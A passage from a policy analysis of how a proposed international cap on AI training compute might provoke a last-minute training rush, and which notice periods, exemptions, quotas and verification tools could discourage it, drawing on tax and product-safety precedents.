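The draft also has no clause on how or when it enters into force. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives a rough expectation of one to two years. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty as a precedent for a numerical cap and say it hindered the development of larger warheads, but they do not mention in that passage the twenty-one months before the treaty's limit applied.

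An earlier draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil has the same cap of 10^24 FLOP, but it would prohibit possessing and using AI systems above the cap, including existing ones, as well as developing them. If governments enforced that, a developer would gain little from a last big training run before the cap, because it would have to give up the model soon afterwards. But companies would also have to withdraw nearly all of today's leading models, which would make the treaty far harder to agree on.

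| | MIRI draft | Miotti–Wasil draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on new training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Duty threshold | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Existing models above the cap | People may keep using them | No possession or use |
| Further training of those models | Up to 10^23 FLOP a run | None |
| Runs under way | Halt when discovered | No specific rule |
| Start | No clause | 60 days after the second ratification |

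The Miotti–Wasil text does not explain how governments would recall models that people have already downloaded. It also counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training at lower precision, so a strict reading would miss much of the compute. Its sixty days start only after ratification, which can take years, so the full lead time is longer. Neither draft contains a standstill for the period between signing and entry into force.

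### How far talks between the United States and China had got

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit training. China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an "intergovernmental dialogue" after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two sides agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

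The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the two leaders had agreed to prefer "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept using "artificial intelligence". Some websites have reported signed accords with compute caps, but no reliable source supports these claims.

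A cap is unlikely to come soon by this route. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September visit, expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several modest arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. It argues that in both countries the officials who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the authority to act on the results. An earlier channel, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, ended with the change of American president. The only concrete step that accompanied it was a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

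In the decision rule, p is therefore low now, so a developer has little reason to hurry because of these talks. That could change quickly if the two governments began to discuss numbers. If the talks then lasted a year or more, developers would have a long warning before anyone signed anything, as buyers of memory chips did in 2024 when they heard rumours of export controls.

### What existing chips could do before a deadline

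The compute available before a deadline is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in training, and the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision suitable for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40% is a reasonable share. For 100,000 chips over one day:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

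Such a cluster would pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues calculate just under three hours because they assume 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

The largest developers can do more. Leading projects use up to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as the H100, so 400,000 of them would roughly match a million H100s. This table compares such a cluster with the smaller one. The first row uses the notice Nvidia actually got for some chips in 2023, and the last uses the time between the signing of the 1974 treaty and the start of its limit.

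| Lead time | 100,000 H100s | Equivalent of 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 637 days | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP |

The smaller cluster would need 145 days to repeat Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the larger one about two weeks. With 90 days' notice, the owner of the larger cluster could start and finish a run six times the size of Grok 4's.

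These totals are upper limits because they assume that a developer uses every chip for one run from the first day to the last. Normally, many of the chips serve customers or run experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that a company uses a quarter of its chips for its main training run. It could make a last run four times as large by diverting the rest, but it would lose sales and stop most of its research until the run ended. Those losses are part of H, the cost of haste.

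A developer with a long lead time would also do better to wait before starting, because training methods keep improving. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Waiting leaves less time to train but allows a better method. If the cap starts in T years and the developer waits s years, a run on a fixed set of chips is equivalent to (T − s) × 3^s years of training with today's methods. This is highest when the run lasts 1/ln 3 years, or about eleven months.

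With 637 days' notice, the developer would therefore wait about ten months and then train until the deadline. This would be equivalent to using about 30% more compute in a run that started on the first day. The estimate assumes that a developer cannot switch methods mid-run, which is only partly true, but it suggests that a rush could be hard to see at first. The American rush after the 1974 treaty also began with ten quiet months, though mainly for other reasons.

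### When there is time to build

A long enough lead time lets developers add chips as well as use the ones they have. The fastest well-known example is xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. The company says it got 100,000 chips running there in 122 days in 2024, after being told the job would take 24 months, then doubled the number in another 92 days. It saved time by moving into an empty factory.

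Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips starts building a second site of the same size on the day of the announcement. With 90 days' notice, the second site opens too late even at xAI's speed. At that speed, a year's notice gives it 243 days of operation before the cap and raises the total compute by two-thirds. With 637 days' notice, it raises the total by four-fifths, to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If construction takes the full 24 months, the site opens three months after the cap starts, even with 637 days' notice, and adds no compute before the cap.

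So with a lead time of up to about four months, a company could only hurry a training run on existing chips, unless it had a site that was already nearly finished. With between four months and two years, the outcome depends on how fast the company can find a building, electricity and chips. Developers could not all expand at once, because Nvidia already sells nearly everything it can make, and some of one company's extra chips would have to come out of another's order. Truck buyers faced a similar limit in 2026, when factory schedules were full.

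Over a long lead time, ordinary growth could matter more than the rush to act before the cap, because most of the training might have happened anyway. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's size in July 2025 to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, although no public figure confirms that it did. Another 637 days of the same growth would take it to around 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The larger cluster could not do that much in the whole period, so even keeping up with the trend would take a lot of construction.

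With three months' notice, growth alone would make the largest training run only about 50% bigger. A developer could easily exceed that by moving its other chips onto a final run, in which case most of the increase would be a response to the deadline.

### Who could take part in a rush

If the cap is low, many more organisations could train a model above it before it takes effect. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so many companies and some universities could finish one within a few months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a month on 100,000 H100s, ten months on 10,000 and eight years on 1,000. Only a small number of developers could rush to exceed a cap at that level, and governments would know who most of them are.

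Smaller organisations would gain less from rushing, however. An organisation with 1,000 chips that rushed to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would get one only slightly better than the cap allows, so V − A is small. The owner of a million chips would get a model thousands of times larger than any it could lawfully train afterwards.

Scher and colleagues' plan for finding chips pays close attention to how long a forbidden run would take. An appendix compares that time, for clusters of different sizes, with the date by which authorities should have the cluster under monitoring:

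| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring in place by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most of these cluster sizes, inspectors would arrive shortly before a cluster could finish a forbidden run that it began on the first day. But some clusters of intermediate size could finish before inspectors arrive. A cluster of 5,000 chips, for example, could pass the cap in two and a half days but might not be monitored until day 10. This gap matters less because a small number of very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, and inspectors would reach those first.

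The agreement's main text is stricter and gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100s. Both schedules start when the agreement enters into force, so they guard against secret runs after the deadline. Open runs before the deadline would be lawful, and monitoring could only record them.

Scher and colleagues want governments to track all clusters above 1,000 H100s before the agreement starts. In the staged path that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes, the United States and China would also notify each other of major training runs before they negotiated any limits. That would make a rush easier to see, but a government that saw the other getting ahead might hurry as a result.

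### A trained model can be copied and improved

The American tests of 1975 and 1976 produced knowledge, but to turn it into weapons the government still had to build every warhead from scarce nuclear material. The laboratories also expected the designs to become harder to reproduce as materials and staff changed. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can easily copy, running as many copies as the available chips allow. A cap on training would make more chips available for this, since their owners could no longer use them for large training runs.

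The owner can also improve the model's results without more training by giving it more computing time, better tools and better instructions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone could discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better on an important test. Their MIRI draft restricts training methods but not prompting, because prompting does not change the model itself. Developers could also distill smaller models from the existing one, although under the draft inspectors might stop them if a run exceeds 10^22 FLOP.

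The most serious possibility is a model that can do AI research, because it might find more efficient training methods that let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute than the cap allows. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained such a model. Once one exists, they argue, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take much more intrusive monitoring. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing forbidden work.

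A cap on training therefore protects best against abilities that no model yet has. If a last training run before the deadline produced such an ability, the cap would come too late to prevent it, and a grandfathering clause would let the developer legally keep the model.

### How long the advantage would last

AI models normally go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If models went out of date as quickly under a cap, the benefit of a rush would disappear within a year or so, and governments could treat the rush as a temporary nuisance.

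But rivals catch up partly by training larger models, and under a cap they would have to rely on better methods alone. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years. It would match a model trained with 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP, the most that the larger cluster could do in 637 days, after about 9.1 years. By this estimate, a developer that rushed from Grok 4's training size to the larger one would gain almost three and a half years.

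The estimate depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. MIRI thinks they have recently been improving much faster than threefold a year. At tenfold a year, the same rush would gain only about 1.6 years. But the MIRI draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. If those restrictions worked, newer models would take longer to overtake old ones, and for as long as the agreement lasted, a model rushed to completion before the cap might stay ahead of any that could lawfully be trained under it.

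The better an agreement works at stopping progress, the longer it preserves the lead of whoever trained the largest model just before it started. Indian officials made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its cut-off date had already passed, so India could not have gained recognition by hurrying. By contrast, if a cap exempted every model finished by a future date, developers could still qualify by hurrying to finish before then.

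Computing time limits the advantage of a rushed model. Very large models are expensive to run, so a company with few chips may get more use from a small, newer one. Customers also want up-to-date knowledge, and an old model can look up recent information but has not learned it. Both problems reduce a rushed model's commercial value more than its military value, since a government might need it for only a few important tasks.

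### Models that companies have not released

The public may never have seen some of the models that a cap would exempt. A developer normally tests a finished model for some time before releasing it, and can keep a model only for its own staff.

The MIRI draft would exempt models trained before the agreement, including unreleased ones. A company could therefore keep using a model it had judged too dangerous to release, unless negotiators made an exception. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, goes by the date a model reaches the market.

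Unreleased models also make a rush harder to measure. Outsiders usually learn about a training run when the company releases the result, and only then estimate its compute. If companies stopped releasing their largest models, the public record would show a slowdown even if training continued or sped up. Someone would also have to establish when each model was finished, and the developer holds the records, just as Japan controlled the evidence on whether the Mutsu was complete in 1921. Outsiders also can't watch a model being trained the way foreign attachés could watch a shipyard.

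### Would announcing a pause speed up training?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would push research into countries with looser rules and increase the chance of a sudden jump in AI abilities when the pause ended, because faster chips and better ideas would have accumulated by then. The same reasoning applies before a pause begins, since developers that expect to lose the right to train large models have a reason to train them while they can, and may skip safety tests to save time.

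Scher and colleagues think waiting is the greater danger. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that monitoring gets harder every year without an agreement because there are more chips in more places. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible choice is to brake. Scher and colleagues also expect advance warning to help, because companies that know an agreement is coming could install monitoring equipment early, so that inspectors only have to check it.

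They do concede that bringing data centres under monitoring in stages might give governments more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret sites. They do not apply this reasoning about delay to lawful training before the start date, where the incentive to use the extra time is stronger because nobody has to hide anything.

Belrose's argument, extended in this way, is an objection to giving notice, and Scher and colleagues object to delay, so both arguments would count against a cap that governments announce two years ahead. The best-known call for a pause, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked developers to stop immediately, with no lead time, but no leading developer stopped.

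How much an announcement would speed up training depends largely on how much slack developers have. Companies that already buy every chip they can get and train as fast as they can could do little more training within three months, except by diverting chips from serving customers and running experiments. With a longer lead time, they could also build data centres faster, but an announcement would discourage some construction. Investors might hesitate to pay for a data centre that will open after the cap starts, although it could still earn money by running existing models.

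The earlier cases suggest that a credible cap would cause a rush. The AI Act's duties required little of developers, and their releases showed no sign of a rush in 2025. But a cap at 10^24 FLOP would block nearly everything that leading developers are trying to do, much as the 150-kiloton limit ruled out tests that the weapons laboratories wanted, and the developers already have the chips. A proposed pause that companies do not expect to happen gives them much less reason to hurry than the commercial race does.

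## Ways to foresee and discourage a rush

The number of developers who would rush to act before an AI cap takes effect depends partly on what the rules let them keep afterwards. Legal scholars treat this as a question of transition policy, which concerns how far a new law should spare people who acted under the old one.

### Should the law shield people from its own changes?

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that in general governments should not shield businesses from losses caused by changes in the law. Businesses face many uncertainties, and governments mostly leave them to cope. He saw no strong economic reason to treat uncertainty about future laws differently.

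Kaplow (2003) explains in *Transition Policy* that if a government promises to pay for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. Likewise, a company that expects an exemption invests too much in a product that may turn out to be dangerous. If it expected no exemption, it would invest less as a ban became more likely. A developer that expected to lose its largest models under a future cap would have less reason to train them, even before anyone announced a date.

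The argument depends on the new rule being a good one. Kaplow accepts that fear of a mistaken ban discourages useful investment. The argument also depends on people believing the government, and they will stop believing it if it promises no exemptions and then keeps granting them.

Kaplow prefers compensating producers to exempting them from a new rule, because with compensation the dangerous activity still stops. An exemption lets existing producers carry on, and a delay lets new ones start as well. He warns that people may invest faster during a delay, especially if the law will exempt whatever exists when the delay ends. The draft agreement by MIRI's researchers would combine a delay with such an exemption if governments signed it a year before it entered into force. Kaplow would often prefer a slightly weaker rule now to the full rule later, because the last bit of extra strictness usually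 adds little. For AI, that could mean a high cap that starts at once and comes down in stages.

Shavell's case for grandfathering is strongest where old equipment already does most of what the new rule requires, as the old factory's soot filter does. A very large AI model has no equivalent of the filter, so exempting it leaves in place all the risk that the cap was meant to prevent. Shavell also allows for exemptions where no earlier standard existed but adapting would be expensive, as withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use would be. But he says exemptions lead firms to start a harmful activity early in order to qualify, which he counts as a reason to grant fewer. Building rules that protect health and safety often apply to old buildings too.

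The main objection to Kaplow comes from fairness and the rule of law. In a 1994 judgment that Shavell quotes, the US Supreme Court said that people should have the chance to know the law and act on it, and that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted". Kaplow thinks this argument is circular, since people expect exemptions only where governments usually grant them. That is a good answer to anyone claiming a permanent exemption, but not to a developer facing punishment for a training run that was lawful at the time, because nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet. A cut-off on the day of the announcement avoids most of this problem, because anyone who starts a run after that day knows what will happen to the model.

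Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, notes that firms mostly can't insure themselves against new laws, because one law causes losses for many policyholders at once. He concludes that the law should change less sharply than it otherwise would. Kaplow had pointed out that large companies already spread such risks among many shareholders, so Shavell's argument applies more to a small firm that depends on one model than to the leading developers.

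### Cigarettes before the Budget

British tax law has detailed anti-forestalling rules, which limit what people can gain by acting just before a tax rises. Tobacco companies pay duty when they release cigarettes from a factory or warehouse for sale in Britain, so if they expect the Budget to raise the duty, they can release months of stock beforehand at the old rate. The tobacco rule uses a quota to limit the gain from this.

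The *Tobacco Products Duty Act 1979*, as amended in 2015, lets the tax authority, HMRC, restrict tobacco releases for up to three months before an expected duty rise. HMRC's *Excise Notice 85c* (2024) set restrictions from 1 September that year to 30 October, the assumed Budget date. A company that had released 366 million cigarettes in the year to 30 June, or a million a day, would have released 60 million at the same rate over the 60 days HMRC counted. HMRC would have allowed it 90% of that, or 54 million, with no more than 60% of the allowance, or 32.4 million, in either month.

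The company needed HMRC's written confirmation of its allowance before it could release anything, and warehouse keepers had to hold a copy. The company had 15 working days from the rise to declare what it had released. The penalty for exceeding the allowance was twice the lost duty, or one and a half times if the company promptly admitted the breach.

According to the government's explanatory notes, *Section 56* (2015), the monthly ceiling was introduced because manufacturers had kept within their earlier quotas but released a large amount in March, just before the Budget. The law also protects the companies, since HMRC cannot set a total below 80% of their past rate.

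Extra releases in July and August do not raise that autumn's quota, because the base year ends in June. But the notice does not restrict releases in those months, so a company willing to pay duty early could still build up some stock in the shops. HMRC also has to guess the Budget date. In 2025 it moved its assumed date by a week, which lengthened the period from 80 days to 87, according to HMRC's *Excise Notice 85c* (2025). Publishing the guess can also reveal the government's plans. Tax Journal inferred from the 2020 notice that the Budget might fall on 18 November. This does little harm when everyone expects tobacco duty to rise, but a similar notice could be the first warning of an AI cap.

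### Paying in December for delivery in March

On 22 June 2010 the British government announced that value added tax (VAT) would rise from 17.5% to 20% on 4 January 2011. The rate on a sale usually depends on when the seller sends an invoice or receives payment. A customer could therefore pay in December for something due in March and avoid the increase of 2.5 percentage points.

The *Finance (No. 2) Act 2010* took back that saving on deals that looked artificial. It added a 2.5% charge if the buyer could not reclaim all the VAT and at least one of these conditions applied:

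- the buyer and seller had ties, such as common ownership;
- the deal was worth more than £100,000;
- the seller financed the early payment;
- the invoice was not payable for at least six months.

Suppose a hospital that could not reclaim VAT paid £1 million in December for scanners that arrived in March. Paying early would save it £25,000 in VAT, but the seller would owe a charge of the same amount on 4 January and could normally add it to the price. The charge would not apply if the hospital met only the £100,000 condition and paying in advance was normal commercial practice.

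The VAT rules applied to deals from the day they were announced, before Parliament had passed them. Gauke (2010), then a Treasury minister, told Parliament that day that they would not affect genuine commercial transactions. A family that bought a sofa and took delivery in December still paid 17.5%. The VAT rules targeted purchases brought forward only on paper, whereas the tobacco rule limits real activity. An AI cap might need both kinds of rule, to deter training runs started only on paper and to limit real runs before the cap takes effect.

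### A cap of 10^27 FLOP, announced a year ahead

A hypothetical case helps to compare the tools. Governments announce a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training runs that will start in twelve months and permanently exempt every model finished by then. A developer with chips equivalent to a million H100s is considering one last training run of 10^28 FLOP, which would take about 290 days.

Suppose the best model the developer could train under the cap is worth $6 billion, and each doubling of training compute adds $1.2 billion. The larger model is then worth $10 billion. Diverting the chips would cost $2 billion in lost customers and delayed research, however long the run took. The developer puts the chance that the cap will apply at 80%.

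Under the decision rule, hurrying is worth 80% of the $4 billion difference, or $3.2 billion. Hurrying costs $2 billion, so the developer hurries and expects to be $1.2 billion better off. The developer would not hurry if it expected to keep less than $2.5 billion of the advantage once the cap began, because 80% of that amount would be less than the $2 billion cost.

### An earlier cut-off or a standstill

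If the cap exempts only models finished by the day of the announcement, the developer will have to give up its new model as soon as the cap starts. Negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty chose a cut-off date that had already passed. Similarly, a Massachusetts statute that Shavell cites protects buildings lawfully begun, and permits issued, before the first public notice of a hearing on a new zoning rule.

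For AI, governments would need a reliable record of which models existed on the day of the announcement, so developers would have to register them almost immediately. Developers that expected the announcement could still rush before it. A developer might also distill its forbidden model into a smaller, lawful one before the deadline. If distillation preserved more than $2.5 billion of the advantage, the rush would still be profitable.

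A standstill would start even earlier, during the talks. Kennedy set a precedent in June 1963 when he promised not to test in the atmosphere, but he controlled the American test programme. To keep a similar promise on AI training, a president would need a law, licence conditions or the companies' consent. In the invented case, a voluntary standstill works only if breaking it would cost the developer more than $1.2 billion in lost contracts and reputation. Whichever country is ahead also has a reason to prolong the talks, and companies can use the pause to prepare runs that start the day it ends.

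### Less notice, or a quota

Shorter notice discourages a rush by leaving less time to train. In 122 days the developer could finish a run of about 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, worth $2.5 billion more than the best lawful model, so it would not rush with less notice. With 30 days it could barely reach the cap. The United States gave at most two weeks' notice of its 2022 chip controls. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* normally requires at least 30 days.

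If an AI cap took effect with almost no notice, inspectors would have to be ready on the first day, and governments would have to agree to apply the treaty before ratifying it. Governments would also have to draft the treaty in secret, because a leak would give developers more notice.

A quota limits what people do during the lead time without shortening it. American safety standards cover only products made after they take effect, so manufacturers could stockpile products that don't meet them beforehand. The law lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission forbid manufacturers to produce at a much higher rate than in an earlier base period. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited stockpiling* (2026) applies this to lawn mowers. In 2022 the commission did the same for chests of drawers and other clothing storage units. International Trade Today (2022) reported that the commission had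 first proposed 30 days' notice, then extended this to 180 after comments about the time and cost of redesigning the furniture. During those 180 days, no company could make or import non-compliant units at more than 105% of its base-period rate.

For AI, inspectors would have to measure each company's training compute and separate it from work for customers. Suppose the developer in the invented case used 2 × 10^27 FLOP for all its training in the previous year, and the quota allows the same amount again. The developer would not hurry, because its largest possible run would be worth only $1.2 billion more than a lawful one. A monthly ceiling like HMRC's would also spread out any large run and give inspectors more time to notice it.

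A quota based on a company's past totals is much stricter for AI than for cigarettes. If a company's training compute is growing fivefold a year, last year's total is only a fifth of what it would normally use this year. New companies would have no past use to count. And if developers expect governments to set such a quota, they have a reason to train more now.

### Limits on what people can do with an exempt model

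An exemption can also expire. Britain has a new stamp for vaping products, and HMRC's *Countdown to Vaping Products Duty and Stamps Scheme* gives older unstamped stock a grace period from 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027. This lets shops sell what they have but gives them little reason to stockpile. Shavell criticises the unlimited exemption for American power stations on similar grounds, because old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve.

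Suppose the larger model's $4 billion advantage is spread evenly over four years. An exemption of less than two and a half years would then stop the rush, provided developers expected governments to keep to the end date. If the exemption lasted one year but the developer saw an even chance that governments would make it permanent, it would expect to keep $2.5 billion and lose nothing by hurrying. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems in 2026 makes such an expectation more reasonable. Under a cap that slows progress elsewhere, an old model's later years might also be worth more than its first.

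Governments could instead limit how people run old models, for example by restricting the number of chips or the permitted uses. In the invented case, these limits would have to remove more than $1.5 billion of the advantage. They would also need the intrusive monitoring that Scher and colleagues want to avoid. Governments could also restrict further training of old models. Many zoning rules end a building's exemption if the owner spends more than half the building's value on alterations, and a model could similarly lose its exemption once further training passed a set amount.

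### Limits on chips

Governments could also limit the number of chips used in each run. Keeping every year-long run in the invented case below 10^27 FLOP would require a limit of about 79,000 H100s per run. A looser limit of 330,000 would still make the rush unprofitable. A freeze on buying new chips would not affect the developer in this case, which already owns a million, but it would stop others from acquiring as many during the year.

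Chips are easier to count than operations because they are physical objects that a few companies make. The American rule that limits H200 exports to China to half the quantity sold at home shows that a government can restrict sales without stopping them. But a limit on chips can start a rush of its own, as when Chinese companies stockpiled memory in 2024. Chip limits would therefore have to start with little notice, even if the cap on training came later.

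| Rule in the invented case | Advantage the developer could keep | Would it hurry? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' notice and a permanent exemption | $4 billion | Yes |
| Exemption only for models finished by the announcement | None, apart from distilled models | Probably not |
| Voluntary standstill | $4 billion | Yes, unless breaking it costs over $1.2 billion |
| 60 days' notice | $1.3 billion | No |
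| Quota of 2 × 10^27 FLOP | $1.2 billion | No |
| Exemption that ends after one year | $1 billion | No, if the end date is credible |
| Running limits that halve the advantage | $2 billion | No |
| Freeze on new chips | $4 billion | Yes |

Some of these tools would be too weak if the developer had a rival. Suppose the developer would lose another $1 billion if a competitor hurried and the developer did not. If it expected the competitor to hurry, it would hurry too whenever doing so would keep an advantage worth more than $1.25 billion. Limits that halved the advantage would no longer stop it, 60 days' notice would narrowly fail, and the quota would barely prevent a rush. Combining tools would leave more room for error, such as a quota during the lead time and an exemption that ends a year after the cap starts.

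### Proving when a run began

Several of these tools depend on dates that developers have a reason to misreport. A run's start date would matter most if governments let developers finish runs already under way. A developer could then start a dozen small runs the day before the cut-off and later enlarge whichever one it wanted.

American engine makers face a similar rule. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, an engine's date of manufacture is typically the day its crankshaft is installed. Manufacturers could therefore install thousands of crankshafts in December and finish the engines later under the old standard. To prevent this, the regulations normally give them 30 days after the end of the model year to finish smaller engines when a new emission standard begins. The regulations also forbid manufacturers to stockpile engines by departing from their usual practice, which the government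 can check by demanding eight years of production and inventory records.

For AI, the equivalent of the crankshaft could be the first training step of the main run. That step is a precise event but takes almost no compute, so the rule would need a second condition. It could require that the run had already used a tenth of its planned compute by the cut-off, or that the developer finish within a fixed number of days. A tenth of a 10^28 FLOP run is 10^27 FLOP, which would take even a million H100s a month.

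These records could support a claimed date:

- **Scheduling logs** show which chips worked on which job, and when.
- **Saved copies of the model** show how far training had got. A developer could give an authority a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code computed from the file. This would prove that the copy existed by that day without revealing its contents.
- **Electricity readings and cloud bills** come partly from other companies, so they are harder to falsify. At Nvidia's rated 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling.
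- **Budgets and staff messages** show what the company planned at the time.

None of these checks is enough alone. Inspectors cannot distinguish training from work for customers by reading a power meter, and a fingerprint shows that a file existed but not how much compute went into it. Inspectors could in principle repeat a short stretch of training between two saved copies of a model and check that the results match. They would also have to check that a "continued" run had not restarted from an old copy with a new design and far more compute. Governments should therefore record the planned size of each run on the cut-off date, as well as its start.

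### Early signs

Some preparations for a rush would be visible months before anyone finished a model.

| Sign | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Budget requests | Extra money that the company or agency must spend before the deadline | Ordinary growth |
| Chip orders | Requests to bring existing deliveries forward | A supplier has spare stock |
| Power contracts | Temporary generators, or short contracts ending near the deadline | Delays in connecting to the grid |
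| Schedules | Shorter safety tests and postponed experiments | A race to launch a product |
| Customer service | Tighter usage limits as chips move to training | A sudden rise in demand |

Changes in timing are usually better evidence of a rush than large totals. AI companies order more chips every year, but a customer that asks for next year's chips this year has probably changed its plans. The 1974 request for extra testing money and Nvidia's attempt in 2023 to deliver orders ahead of schedule were both signs of this kind. Several signs at once, tied to the same date, would be more convincing than any one alone.

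Outsiders also need to know what a company had planned before it expected a limit. Eight years of past records would be little help in an industry that grows fivefold a year. Regular reports on planned training would be more useful. The US Commerce Department proposed such reports in 2024, covering the next six months, but never required them. Reporting would have to begin before governments discussed a cap, since a company that expected a quota would have a reason to exaggerate its plans.

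### Would the parties still agree?

The strongest argument against all these tools is that a limit may never be adopted without generous notice and exemptions. The American weapons agencies opposed the 1974 threshold, and the delay helped win them over. AI companies have more money and customers than the weapons laboratories had, and could lobby hard against a cap that made their newest models illegal. Kaplow recognises that relief can make a reform easier to pass by reducing opposition from the people who would lose from it. He also warns that deciding relief case by case encourages expensive lobbying.

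But regulators can grant a long lead time and still limit what companies or governments do during it. The furniture makers got six times as much notice as the commission had first proposed, but in exchange they could hardly increase their output of the old designs. Some senators wanted a similar restriction in 1974, a quota on large tests. Companies under an AI cap would need months to install monitoring equipment and change their plans, but neither task requires a last training run of 10^28 FLOP.

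Governments could also pay developers to give up their largest models. Kaplow thinks this form of relief does the least harm, and it would remove the reason to keep those models in use. But the payments could be enormous, and a developer that expected compensation for any large model would have a new reason to train one. Paying only for models that existed before the announcement would limit this incentive.

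An agreement between rival countries would be harder to reach. A quota based on past use gives the largest allowance to the country that has trained the most, and an early cut-off lets that country keep the best models. The 1921 ratio between the fleets similarly favoured the navies that were already large. The country that is behind would probably refuse both the quota and the cut-off unless the leader also agreed to stop using its largest models by a fixed date.
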